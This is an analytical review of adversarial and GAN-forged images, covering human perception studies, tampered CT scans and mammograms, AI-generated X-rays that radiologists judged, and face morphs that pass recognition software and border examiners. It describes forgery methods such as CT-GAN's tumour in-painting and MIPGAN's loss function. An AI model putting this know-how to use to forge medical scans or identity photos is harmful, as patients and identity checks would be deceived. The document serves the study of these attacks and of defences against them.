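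Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, tried to make human faces look like monkey faces, among other changes. One of their methods used CycleGAN, an image-to-image translation GAN that doesn't need matched pairs of examples. They translated each human face into a monkey face and blended the result into the original until the change reached a set size. They tested typical pixel changes of about 14 to 28 out of 255. Human participants saw each picture for 1.5 seconds and had no time limit for answering.

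CycleGAN was among the most effective methods for turning human faces into monkey faces, along with one that the researchers guided with recordings from monkeys' brains. Blending in a real human face worked better for turning monkey faces or noise into human faces. Images designed to mislead 14 ordinary networks were "essentially ineffective" on people, even when the noise was easy to see. Those images came from a method based on the one Elsayed and colleagues used, so the small effect that Elsayed's method had on hurried viewers may largely disappear when people have more time. As with the animals, a human face that contains part of a monkey's face has no obvious correct label.

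In the most recent experiment, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for disagreement between people and machines. For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, they searched the possible outputs of BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet, for images that two adversarially trained classifiers would label differently. One classifier might confidently label an image "lion" and the other "race car". They made 1,008 such images using four classifiers, and 60 people chose between the two labels with no time limit. The images were generated from scratch, so there was again no perturbation to measure.

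Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images designed for it. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers compared on each image agrees with whichever label a person picks. But the individual rates could have been much further from 50%. A classifier that judged these images as people do could have matched their choices about 86% of the time, with its opponents doing correspondingly worse.

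A fairer comparison used 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that weren't used to make the images. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. People therefore judged the images fairly consistently, and the classifiers' outputs often differed from those judgments.

A GAN produced images that misled well-defended classifiers, while people with unlimited time mostly agreed on what they saw, which is close to the opposite of misperception. However, some of the images were ambiguous, and participants could not answer "neither". Reznik and colleagues see no conflict with Gaziv and colleagues' results. Adversarial training constrains a classifier only near natural photographs, so the classifier can share some of people's sensitivities there and still distinguish lions from race cars very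 differently than people do.

### What the two sides disagree about

Veerabadran and colleagues take the above-chance shifts as evidence that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. The direction of the shifts supports this interpretation, since random noise would not make people favour the network's answer. They also found that images which shifted an unfamiliar network more tended to shift people more, although the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.29). In another experiment, people preferred perturbations from networks that rely more on shape, and those perturbations contained more visible edges.

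Brain research offers some indirect support. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) compared models of the brain's visual areas using recorded brain scans. The main result, given in the title, fits the large difference Gaziv and colleagues found between robustified and standard networks. But the study did not test what people report seeing.

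Dujmović and colleagues argue that, although people respond to some of these patterns, the effects are too small and too dependent on the experiment to show that people and machines recognise objects in similar ways. They point out that in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, human accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points on images that networks misclassified with high confidence. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* notes that even robust networks make a different pattern of errors from people.

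The two positions are largely compatible. A 52% choice rate is good evidence of a shared sensitivity, but an effect that small is a very weak way to deceive anyone. The sceptics' point matters more for an attacker who needs a reviewer to misread one particular image. Veerabadran and colleagues worry instead that a tiny bias could matter if someone applied it to images seen by millions of people, for example to make a politician look more trustworthy. They did not test this, and a perturbation that makes a photograph slightly more cat-like may not have an equivalent for trust.

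### Fooling someone who can keep looking

Elsayed and colleagues could call their participants mistaken because people with more time gave the original label. They acknowledge that this standard can't show that people with unlimited time are wrong. Showing that requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on people's visual judgement.

In an optical illusion, two lines of equal length can look unequal however long a person stares at them, but measuring them with a ruler shows they are equal. A similar test of adversarial images would ask about something measurable in the altered picture itself, such as which of two lines is longer or how many dots there are. A record of what was in front of the camera is less useful. If an attacker has painted a snake over a hose, the original object is still recorded as a hose, but a viewer who answers "snake" has correctly identified what the altered picture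 shows.

For everyday objects, the test would need several safeguards. Viewers should be able to look at the picture for as long as they want, and to name the object in their own words or say they aren't sure. A control group should see noise of the same size that isn't aimed at any answer. There should also be independent evidence that the original object remains visible, for instance if viewers can point out its parts once they're told what it is. If most viewers still confidently gave the wrong answer, it would be reasonable to say the image had fooled them.

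None of these experiments meets that standard. The untimed cat and dog task raised the error rate by only 4.6 percentage points, possibly because the noise hid parts of the animals. Gaziv and colleagues changed most people's answers, but they showed each picture for less than a second, and the altered pictures may no longer have shown the original animal. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human* (2025) describes generated images that networks can't clearly assign to either of two labels, and people also disagree about them. An attacker might be able to exploit such an image by tailoring it to one viewer, but it is hard to say that viewer is wrong when other people disagree about what the image shows.

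## Radiologists and tampered scans

A forged scan can mislead a radiologist who reads it correctly, and such attacks are the best evidence that one altered image can get past both software and experts. In a 2019 experiment, screening software and radiologists who didn't know about the forgeries both diagnosed cancer in nearly every patient whose scan had an added tumour. Later studies that asked radiologists to look for fakes had much more mixed results.

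Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Jekyll* that a faint perturbation is a poor way to attack a hospital, because it might make software report a disease, but a radiologist who looks at the X-ray will still see a healthy patient. Their GAN therefore draws visible signs of disease into chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. They report that medical professionals believed the disease was present and couldn't tell the fakes from real images. Their argument assumes that a doctor examines the image independently, so it has less force where staff accept the software's answer.

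### How CT-GAN forges a lung scan

A three-dimensional CT scan of the lungs can contain over 157 million points, far more than a GAN could handle in 2019. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by altering only a small cube of the scan at a time.

They trained two generators, one to add tumours and one to remove them. Both in-paint the centre of the cube. The first generator trained only on cubes that contained a large nodule, 10 to 16 millimetres across, so it learned to fill every gap with one. The second trained on cubes with tiny, harmless nodules, so it learned to fill the gap with almost normal tissue.

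The discriminator receives the filled centre together with its surroundings, so it can penalise a tumour that looks real by itself but doesn't fit the lung around it. After the generator fills the gap, the program adds noise to match the rest of the scan and blends the cube back in.

Like the mammogram generators that Zhou and colleagues built, CT-GAN is not trained to mislead diagnostic software. Any software that recognises cancer should respond to a realistic picture of it, so the attacker doesn't need access to the program a hospital uses.

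### Three radiologists and a screening program

Mirsky and colleagues hired three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience. Each read 80 complete lung scans, at about ten minutes per scan, without knowing what the experiment was for. Thirty scans had tumours added and 30 had real cancers removed. The other 20 were untouched, half with cancer and half without. The researchers gave the same scans to a screening model that had won a million-dollar competition for diagnosing lung cancer.

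The table counts patients rather than individual tumours.

| Reader | Diagnosed cancer where it had been added | Missed cancer where it had been removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 5 years | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 7 years | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Screening model | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The radiologists read the untouched scans accurately, finding cancer in 29 of 30 readings of sick patients and raising no false alarms about healthy ones. They thought all the added tumours needed follow-up and that a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise where a tumour had been removed.

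Mirsky and colleagues report success rates of 99.2% for added tumours and 95.8% for removed ones. The first figure matches their table if the screening model counts as a fourth reader (119 of 120), but the same count for removals gives 107 of 120, or 89.2%. The radiologists alone missed 81 of 90 removals, or 90%. The published 95.8% would fit if the radiologists had missed 85 and the model all 30. Mirsky and colleagues write that the model "was fooled completely", but their table shows that it still found cancer in four of the 30 patients. The attack was still very effective, with a success rate of about 90% for removals based on the table.

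Because the radiologists and the model read the same scans, the experiment can show that tampered scans fooled both. The model diagnosed cancer in all 30 patients with added tumours, so every such scan that misled a radiologist also misled the model: 29 scans for one radiologist and 30 for each of the others. For removals, the overlap depends on whether the model and the radiologist caught the same patients. At least 22 to 24 of the 30 scans, depending on the radiologist, and at most 26 got past both the model and a given radiologist.

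The tampered scans fooled both a diagnostic program and an unsuspecting expert, but no tamper detector checked them. A hospital that also ran a forensic check would be harder to fool, at least if its detector had been trained on similar forgeries.

The study also had only three readers, none with more than seven years of experience. Mirsky and colleagues argue that more readers probably wouldn't have changed the results because these three and the model agreed so closely. That agreement makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't show how a specialist with 20 years in chest imaging would perform.

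### What changed when the radiologists knew

In a second trial, Mirsky and colleagues told the same radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the forgeries in 20 new scans. The attack's reported success rates fell to 70% for added tumours and 90% for removed ones.

These averages again include the screening model, which a warning can't affect. Elsewhere in the paper, Mirsky and colleagues give the rates for the radiologists alone as 60% and 87%. There were only five scans of each kind, so these rates represent 9 and 13 of 15 readings. Even if the 15 readings were independent, the 60% would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 80%. The warning clearly helped with added tumours, but the trial was too small to show by how much.

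Knowing about the tampering helped the radiologists much less with removals. They identified the removal at only 2 of 30 spots where a tumour had been removed, and they reported removals at 5 of 23 unaltered spots. Removals are harder to find because they leave a patch of ordinary-looking lung among many others, with no added tumour for a suspicious reader to inspect.

Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether the attack needed a GAN. They cut ten real tumours out of other patients' scans and used a program to paste them into healthy scans. The radiologist with five years' experience then tried to tell these forgeries from ten scans with real cancer. This radiologist caught all ten pasted tumours but also called three of the ten genuine scans fake. The pasted tumours had visible flaws such as severed airways, mismatched noise and edges that didn't line up.

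This control shows that radiologists can recognise a crude forgery, so CT-GAN didn't succeed just because they accept anything on the screen. But Mirsky and colleagues overstate the contrast when they say that CT-GAN succeeds nearly every time. It did so only with radiologists who suspected nothing, whereas this radiologist was looking for forgeries. The fairer comparison is with the forewarned trial, where CT-GAN's added tumours succeeded 60% of the time. In that trial, the same radiologist had also noticed a pattern that gave several of them away.

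### Five radiologists and the redrawn mammograms

Zhou and colleagues tested their altered mammograms on software and radiologists separately. Their diagnostic model had classified 363 of the original test images correctly, but it misclassified 251 of these after they were altered. Removing signs of cancer misled the model much more often (42 of 44 images) than adding them (209 of 319).

Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether mammograms were real or fake, or said they were unsure. Nobody asked them for a diagnosis, so the study shows how often they noticed a forgery but not whether the forgeries would have changed their medical decisions.

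The readers first looked at 100 images that they knew were real. They later judged a mixed set of 436 images, about half of them fake. For training, they saw 100 real mammograms, each beside its forged version and a picture of the difference between the two. They then judged a new mixed set of 440.

A reader can catch more fakes by calling more images fake. The sensitivity index d′ (d-prime) corrects for this by comparing the share of fakes a reader catches with the share of real images the reader wrongly calls fake. It converts each share into a position on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. A d′ of 0 means the reader can't tell real from fake. A reader with no bias towards either answer is right about 69% of the time at a d′ of 1 and about 84% at a d′ of 2.

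Before training, for example, Reader 1 caught 29% of the fakes, which corresponds to −0.55 on the normal curve, and did not accept 6% of the real images, which corresponds to −1.55. The difference, d′, is 1.00. The d′ values below are calculated from the published rates and count the few "unsure" answers about real images as rejections.

| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes caught, before → after training | Real images accepted, before → after | d′, before → after |
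|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 1.00 → 0.51 |
| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 0.41 → 0.36 |
| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | over 2 → 1.91 |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 2.11 → 2.17 |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 0.13 → −0.23 |

The share of fakes caught is misleading by itself. Reader 5 initially caught more fakes than Reader 1 but also rejected 39% of the real images, so Reader 5 did barely better than guessing. Reader 4 did far better than either, despite having half of Reader 1's experience.

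Reader 4 was also quick, taking about seven seconds per image in the first mixed set, while Reader 5 took about 19. Under the instructions, readers could take as long as they thought reasonable, so Reader 5's poor result probably wasn't due to haste.

The separate results for the model and the readers give only a range for the share of fakes that fool both. If the model gets 69% of the fakes wrong and a reader misses 71%, between 40% and 69% get past both. The table gives this range for each reader before training, first for all the fakes and then for those with cancer removed.

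| Reader | Fakes missed | Joint evasion, all fakes | Removals missed | Joint evasion, removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 40% to 69% | 76% | 71% to 76% |
| 2 | 49% | 18% to 49% | 61% | 56% to 61% |
| 3 | 65% | 34% to 65% | 66% | 61% to 66% |
| 4 | 29% | 0% to 29% | 32% | 27% to 32% |
| 5 | 56% | 25% to 56% | 50% | 45% to 50% |

Reader 4's results are compatible with no fake getting past both the reader and the model. The ranges for removals are much narrower because the model missed almost all of them, so nearly every removal that a reader missed would have got past the model too.

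All these ranges assume that the model would do equally well on the images the readers saw, which is uncertain because the two sets differed. The model's rate comes only from test images that it had originally classified correctly. The readers saw both test images and images used to check the model during development, and these weren't limited to ones the model had classified correctly. Both sets also included few removals, 44 for the model and 38 for the readers. Zhou and colleagues could have avoided the assumption by reporting whether each image had misled the model and each reader.

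### Can radiologists learn to spot fakes?

Zhou and colleagues' results give little support for their conclusion that training showed promise. The readers' average accuracy on the mixed sets was 64% both before and after training. They caught slightly more fakes afterward (49%, up from 46%) but accepted fewer real images (78%, down from 83%).

The individual results are no more encouraging. Reader 1 caught almost the same share of fakes as before but rejected many more real images, which halved d′. Reader 4 hardly changed. Reader 5's d′ fell slightly below zero, meaning this reader was now more likely to reject a real image than a fake one.

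Reader 3 provides the strongest evidence that training helps. After training, this reader caught many more fakes while still accepting nearly all the real images, and overall accuracy rose from 67% to 75%. The small fall in d′ is only weak evidence against this, because when a reader makes almost no mistakes on real images, a few more mistakes can change d′ substantially.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a better course might work, since theirs was basic. Nobody explained the images or answered questions, so the readers had to work out the signs of forgery themselves. They also argue that missed forgeries do more harm than false alarms, so a hospital might accept some extra suspicion. That depends on how rare forgeries are. Before the mixed sets, the readers had judged 100 real images without being told that all were real. Individual readers accepted between 53% and 92% of the images as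 real. Where forgeries are rare, even the best of these readers would raise many false alarms for each forgery caught, as a tamper detector would.

Other studies suggest that practice with a particular generator's images can help specialists spot them. One of the radiologists in the CT-GAN study learned to recognise a recurring flaw in the added tumours. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, nine heart specialists at first did no better than chance at spotting GAN-made heart scans, but their rate of correct answers rose by about 20% on a second attempt. None of them had heard of GANs beforehand, so they had a lot of room to improve. What they learned may not apply to forgeries from a different generator, and none of these studies tested that.

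### Does higher resolution expose a forgery?

A generator must reproduce more texture in a more detailed image, so an expert should find it easier to recognize the image as fake. Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018) found what looks like strong evidence of this in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*. They used an image-to-image translation GAN to add cancer to mammograms or remove it, and tested the results on three radiologists.

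With images of 256 × 256 pixels, only one of the three radiologists did better than chance at spotting the alterations, and only slightly. With images of 512 × 408 pixels, all three spotted them reliably, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.97, where guessing would give 0.5. Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to grid-like flaws that were easier to see at the higher resolution.

But the second test changed more than the resolution. By then, the radiologists knew the results of the first test, the kind of GAN involved and roughly what flaws to expect. They also rated their suspicion on a five-point scale instead of answering yes or no. The experiment can't separate the effect of sharper images from that of better-informed readers.

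Zhou and colleagues made forgeries at 1024 × 832 and 1728 × 1408 pixels and concluded the opposite, that the larger ones were harder to identify. Only Readers 1 and 2 saw both sizes, and their results on the fakes conflicted. Before training, Reader 1 caught 61% of the smaller fakes and 29% of the larger ones, while Reader 2 caught 31% of the smaller ones and 51% of the larger.

Reader 2 accepted 92% of the smaller real images but only 65% of the larger ones, so greater suspicion in general explains much of the apparent success with larger fakes. Both readers did worse with the larger images as measured by d′, which fell from 1.76 to 1.00 for Reader 1 and from 0.91 to 0.41 for Reader 2. This supports Zhou and colleagues' conclusion, but only two readers took part, and practice with one set of images may have affected their judgement of the other.

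The two studies may not conflict. Even Zhou and colleagues' smaller images had about four times as many pixels as Becker and colleagues' larger ones. The studies also used different generators and different amounts of training data, with 680 mammograms in the earlier study and 4,346 in the later one. A generator that can't handle a given resolution will leave obvious flaws, while a better one may use the extra detail to make its images more convincing.

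*High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms* (Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues, 2023) summarises later work that fits this explanation. One team trained a GAN on more than 400,000 mammograms and produced images of up to 1280 × 1024 pixels. In a study, 55 radiologists and 62 other people could not, overall, distinguish these from real mammograms. The generated images were wholly synthetic, though, not altered scans of a particular patient. Full mammograms are also much larger than any of these images, at up to 4096 × 3328 pixels in Zhou and colleagues' collection.

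In Becker and colleagues' second test, the radiologists could tell which images had been altered, but the alterations still made them worse at detecting cancer, which matters more for patients. Measured against the original diagnosis, their AUCs were 0.77 to 0.84 on the untouched images and 0.59 to 0.69 on the altered ones. A doctor who recognises a forgery still doesn't know what the original scan showed, but does have a reason to order another one.

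The alterations made the readers less accurate but didn't reverse their diagnoses. If every added or removed cancer had been fully convincing, a reader with an AUC of 0.8 on the originals should have scored about 0.2 on the altered images. A score of around 0.6 means the readers still tended to rate the patients who really had cancer as more suspicious.

### X-rays from general-purpose AI

By 2025, people could make a passable X-ray without training a generator. Mickael Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them AI-generated. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which published the study in its journal *Radiology*, explains in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) that some of the fakes came from ChatGPT and the others from RoentGen, a diffusion model for chest X-rays.

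The study is relevant because it shows how well current radiologists recognise synthetic images without preparation. However, the images weren't made by GANs, and they weren't adversarial examples, because nobody had designed them to mislead a classifier or evade a detector.

The radiologists first assessed the quality of 154 X-rays and gave diagnoses, without knowing the study's purpose. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) mentioned AI-generated images, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. News reports can misleadingly suggest that 41% is the share of fakes the radiologists caught.

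Once they knew some X-rays were fake, the radiologists distinguished real from fake with an average accuracy of 75% on the ChatGPT set and 70% on the RoentGen set. Individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no difference. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five AI-generated X-rays escaped detection. If that figure applies to the ChatGPT set, the 75% accuracy implies that the radiologists also mistook roughly three in ten real X-rays for fakes.

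Four general-purpose AI models were tested on the same task. GPT-4o, which generated the ChatGPT images, was right 85% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. The published averages don't show how many fakes both a given model and a given radiologist missed.

Fakes from newer generators seem harder to catch, especially when the generator starts from a real X-ray. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four radiologists on images from two such generators. The radiologists caught 56% of the fakes made from a written description alone, but only 34% of those made from a description and a normal X-ray to alter. They flagged 7.6% of the real images as fake.

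The second method resembles a GAN that redraws a patient's scan, and it probably works for the same reason. Most of the ribs, lungs and grain can follow a real example, so the generator has less to create from scratch. Four-fifths of the images in this study were synthetic, a far higher share than in a hospital's workload. Wang and colleagues also didn't check whether the fakes showed the requested disease correctly, so a fake that looked authentic could still have been medically wrong.

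### Is a reader fooled who reads a false scan correctly?

JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that the radiologists in Tordjman's study gave the right diagnosis about 92% of the time for both real and fake X-rays. A fake X-ray has no patient, so for the fakes, "right" must mean that the diagnosis matched what the image was supposed to show.

The best argument that radiologists weren't fooled by tampered scans is that they specialise in interpreting images and normally rely on the hospital to ensure that each one is genuine. Similarly, a translator who accurately translates a forged letter hasn't made a translation error. Blaming the radiologist's eyesight also points to the wrong remedy. If the reading was accurate, better reading won't help much, but a digital signature added by the scanner could reveal that someone had changed the file. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation,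 and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, similarly distinguishes between interpreting an image accurately and knowing that the evidence is authentic.

The opposing argument is that a radiologist's report is meant to inform other doctors about a patient, and may lead them to operate. A radiologist who believes a healthy person has a tumour, because someone forged the scan with CT-GAN to create that belief, has been fooled in the ordinary sense of the word. The comparison with a translator also fails, because a translator doesn't usually vouch for what a letter claims.

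The radiologist in that test caught all ten pasted tumours, which suggests that judging authenticity is at least partly within a radiologist's expertise. Radiologists know how a tumour attaches to the tissue around it and what noise a scanner produces. Missing a forgery is therefore a failure on their part only if the forgery gets these details wrong.

The radiologists in the CT-GAN study were mostly right about what the scans showed, but wrong about whether the scans were genuine and about the patients' condition. The attack doesn't depend on any weakness in human vision, which makes it more dangerous than the faint perturbations that shift people's choices by a few percentage points. For the same reason, it provides little evidence about whether people and machines share such weaknesses.

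If the generator erases a tumour completely, a radiologist who reports healthy lungs has read the altered scan correctly, but if a visible trace remains, the radiologist has missed it. To tell these cases apart, researchers could ask a separate group of experts to describe each altered scan, with no time limit. The CT-GAN results don't include such a check.

### Earlier scans and the patient's history

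The radiologists in these experiments mostly had less information than they would have at work. Hospitals often have a patient's earlier scans, along with notes about symptoms and previous illnesses. Zhou and colleagues expect these records to expose a scan that someone has replaced entirely, because the anatomy wouldn't match. It is less clear whether they would expose a scan in which only the tumour is false.

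If an attacker added a tumour to a scan, an earlier scan would show the same ribs and blood vessels but no tumour, as it would with a real new cancer. Mangaokar and colleagues designed their GAN to withstand comparison with earlier scans. It keeps the features that identify the patient, and an attacker can use it again at later visits to imitate the disease's natural progress. Mirsky and colleagues found that CT-GAN could also control the size of a nodule, which would let an attacker fake its growth from one scan to the next.

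Earlier scans should be much more useful against removals. A tumour that was clearly visible six months ago and has vanished without treatment would puzzle a radiologist who compared the two scans. The comparison wouldn't help if the cancer had appeared since the last scan, if there was no earlier scan, or if the attacker could alter the stored one too.

Added and removed tumours also have different consequences after the diagnosis. An added tumour usually leads to more tests, and a biopsy or an untampered second scan could reveal the forgery. Mirsky and colleagues point out that the attacker may already have succeeded by then, for instance if a frightened politician has withdrawn from an election. If a tumour is removed from a scan, the patient is sent home, so there may be no further test to correct the mistake. In the CT-GAN study, forewarned radiologists also found removals the hardest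 forgeries to identify.

Comparison with a genuine image can help a suspicious radiologist. Wang and colleagues showed each radiologist the fakes they had missed, despite starting from a real X-ray, each beside a real X-ray with the same disease. The radiologists now picked out the fake 79% of the time for one generator and 84% for the other. Allowing for lucky guesses, they probably recognised about 58% and 69% of them. But the real X-ray came from a different patient, and the radiologists knew that exactly one of the pair was fake. An earlier scan of the same patient might make a forgery more obvious, or more convincing because the anatomy matches.

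Comparing a scan with earlier images also helps only if radiologists do it, and *Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes* lists failure to do so among the known causes of error in radiology. Some evidence suggests that radiologists can even miss that an image shows the wrong person. According to *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs*, one large hospital recorded 67 such mix-ups in 1.7 million examinations, or about one in 25,000. After a hospital began attaching a photograph of the patient to each portable X-ray, its staff noticed two in about 8,000. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that many mix-ups normally go unnoticed.

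A patient's history can also help an attacker. *Errors in Radiology* warns that radiologists misread images when they don't know the history, but that clinical information can also lead them to report disease that isn't there. It recommends looking at the images before reading the notes. A fake tumour would fit what a radiologist expects in a lifelong smoker, but might prompt a second look in a healthy 25-year-old.

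## Face images judged by software and by examiners

Passport offices and border controls often check a face with both recognition software and a human examiner. A photograph that combines two people's faces can pass both checks. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment that doesn't appear to have used a GAN. Most recognition systems accept GAN-made versions less often than simple blends.

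### One photograph that matches two people

A face morph is a single image made from photographs of two or more people that resembles each of them. Suppose Anna can't travel under her own name, and Maria looks a bit like her. Maria applies for a passport with a morph of their two faces, and Anna travels on that passport. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a NIST guide for agencies that check identity, Ngan and Grother (2025) explain that a border guard will notice the resemblance and probably let Anna through. Recognition software will also let her through if it calculates a high enough similarity. A morph is most convincing when the two people are the same sex and similar in age and race.

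A morph is an adversarial example because its maker designs it to produce a false match. The guard correctly sees that the picture looks like Anna but mistakes it for a photograph of her, so the error is closer to accepting false content than to misperceiving the image.

The older method is to mark points such as the corners of the eyes on both photographs, line up the points and blend the pixels. This can leave double outlines around the iris or odd patches near the nostrils and lips, which a careful forger retouches by hand.

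A GAN can combine the faces before there are any pixels to blend. Zhang, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *MIPGAN*, started with StyleGAN, a GAN already trained to produce realistic faces. They used another network to estimate the latent code of each photograph, averaged the two codes and had the generator turn the result into a face. A search then adjusted the code over 150 steps to lower

L = 0.0002 L_perceptual + 10 L_identity + L_structure + L_balance

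The perceptual and structure terms keep the morph visually similar to both photographs. The other two terms use ArcFace, a face-recognition network that gives a similarity score for any two faces. If the morph's similarity to the two people is s₁ and s₂, then

L_identity = ½[(1 − s₁) + (1 − s₂)] and L_balance = |s₁ − s₂|.

For example, scores of 0.7 and 0.3 give an identity loss of 0.5 and a balance loss of 0.4. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same identity loss but no balance loss, so they count as a better result. This makes sense because a morph that matches only one of the two people is useless. As in the searches by Zhao and Song and their colleagues, the discriminator is not used after the GAN is trained.

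### How often recognition software accepts a morph

Zhang and colleagues made 2,500 morphs with each method, from photographs of 140 people, and tested them on five recognition systems. They set each system to wrongly match one in 1,000 pairs of different people. The table shows how often a morph matched new photographs of both people. MIPGAN-I was slightly more successful than their other version.

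| Recognition system | Simple blend | Automatically retouched blend | Earlier StyleGAN method | MIPGAN-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec (commercial) | 98.8% | 78.7% | 41.5% | 84.7% |
| Neurotechnology (commercial) | 95.4% | 71.2% | 29.4% | 35.7% |
| ArcFace | 98.0% | 85.0% | 57.0% | 85.9% |
| VGGFace2 | 72.8% | 50.6% | 43.9% | 62.1% |
| LCNN-29 | 90.2% | 64.2% | 68.6% | 87.3% |

MIPGAN-I clearly improved on the earlier GAN method, but the simple blend did best against every system. This may be because a blend keeps pixels from the original photographs, while a GAN redraws both faces and may lose some of the detail that identifies them. Zhang and colleagues also paired people who already looked alike to the software, so randomly chosen pairs would do worse.

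The morphs also remained effective after printing, scanning and compression, which passport photographs often go through. MIPGAN-I's rate against Cognitec fell only from 84.7% to 79.9%.

The identity term helped mainly against ArcFace, the network that the search had used. Without it, MIPGAN-I's rate fell from 85.9% to about 62% against ArcFace, but only from 84.7% to 78.1% against Cognitec. Removing the perceptual term cut the rate against Cognitec to 21.4%. Most of MIPGAN-I's success against Cognitec therefore came from looking like both people, rather than from exploiting a quirk of ArcFace.

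Recognition software has since become more accurate on ordinary photographs, but not much better at rejecting morphs. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* describes a 2026 talk by Mei Ngan of NIST on systems from five leading developers. The systems' overall miss rates had fallen markedly in seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had improved "little if at all".

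Good recognition software has to tolerate ageing, new hairstyles and bad lighting, and a morph halfway between two similar people's faces may fall within that tolerance for both. Slides from NIST (2022) include an example of the trade-off between rejecting morphs and recognising ordinary photographs. One algorithm matched 24% of morphs to both people and missed fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs. Another matched 11% of morphs but missed 2.4% of ordinary photographs.

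### Software that looks for morphs

A morph detector detects only this kind of tampering. Single-image detectors examine only the suspect photograph, which may be all a passport office has. Two-image detectors also use a trusted photograph, such as one taken at a border gate.

Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to flag 1% of genuine photographs. By August 2025, according to NIST, the best detectors could catch up to 100% at the same false alarm rate if they had trained on morphs from the same software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate could fall well below 40%.

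The detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested also did poorly on morphs made by a method they hadn't been trained on. Two detectors trained on MIPGAN-I morphs made no mistakes on new ones. When trained on simple blends instead, they had error rates of 39% and 47% on digital MIPGAN-I morphs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Two-image detectors are more consistent because they mostly compare the identity of the two faces and rely less on traces left by particular software. NIST puts the best at 72% to 90% across different kinds of morph. In the 2026 talk, Ngan said one leading system detected about 72% of morphs with a 1% false alarm rate, and suggested running such systems "behind the scenes" and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. The current comparison on NIST's *FATE MORPH* page uses a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%.

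An examiner then has to decide whether a flagged photograph is a morph. Ngan and Grother suggest comparing scars, moles and ears with a trusted photograph, and checking the score from ordinary recognition software. A score between the typical scores for the same person and for different people may indicate a morph, but it could also result from the age of the passport, for example if it is nine years old. Taking a new, high-quality photograph on the spot helps to distinguish these explanations, especially if the passport is recent.

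### How well do examiners do?

Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, ran the largest of these tests on professionals. They recruited 469 people from more than 40 countries, most of whom checked identities for a living, along with 103 students. Each participant viewed 400 pairs of photographs, knowing that the first in each pair was genuine, and decided whether the second was a morph. They could zoom in and had no time limit. In a second test, 410 of the professionals judged 180 single photographs.

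| Group | Number in first test | Score with a trusted photograph | Score without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-comparison experts | 44 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 40 | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Document examiners, third line | 30 | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Border guards | 30 | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport and visa case handlers | 150 | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Identity experts | 53 | 63.1% | 57.2% |
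| Document examiners, first line | 38 | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Students | 103 | 56.9% | not tested |

The professionals averaged 64.1% with a trusted photograph and 59.0% without one. The border guards' scores are doubtful because both match those listed for the "other" category, which suggests a copying error.

These percentages shouldn't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing, because the paper's breakdown shows that 384 of the 400 pairs contained a morph and only 16 were genuine. Someone who answered "morphed" every time would have scored 96%. Godage and colleagues define accuracy as the average of the scores on morphs and on genuine photographs, which would correct for this imbalance. But the individual scores they report for this test are all multiples of 0.25%, as they would be if each were the share of the 400 answers that were right.

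The first test therefore mostly measured how many morphs people caught. The students may have been worse than the professionals at telling morphs from genuine photographs, or they may just have been more trusting. The face-comparison experts may likewise have scored higher just because they were more suspicious, although their job probably does help.

With a trusted photograph for comparison, the professionals caught about 61% of unretouched digital morphs but also flagged 37% of the genuine pairs, for a d′ of about 0.6, where 0 means no ability to tell real from fake. On single photographs that had been printed and scanned, they caught 68% of the morphs and flagged 60% of the genuine pictures. That is a d′ of only about 0.2, so as a group they could barely tell the printed morphs from the printed originals. Both d′ values come from group averages, and some individuals did far better.

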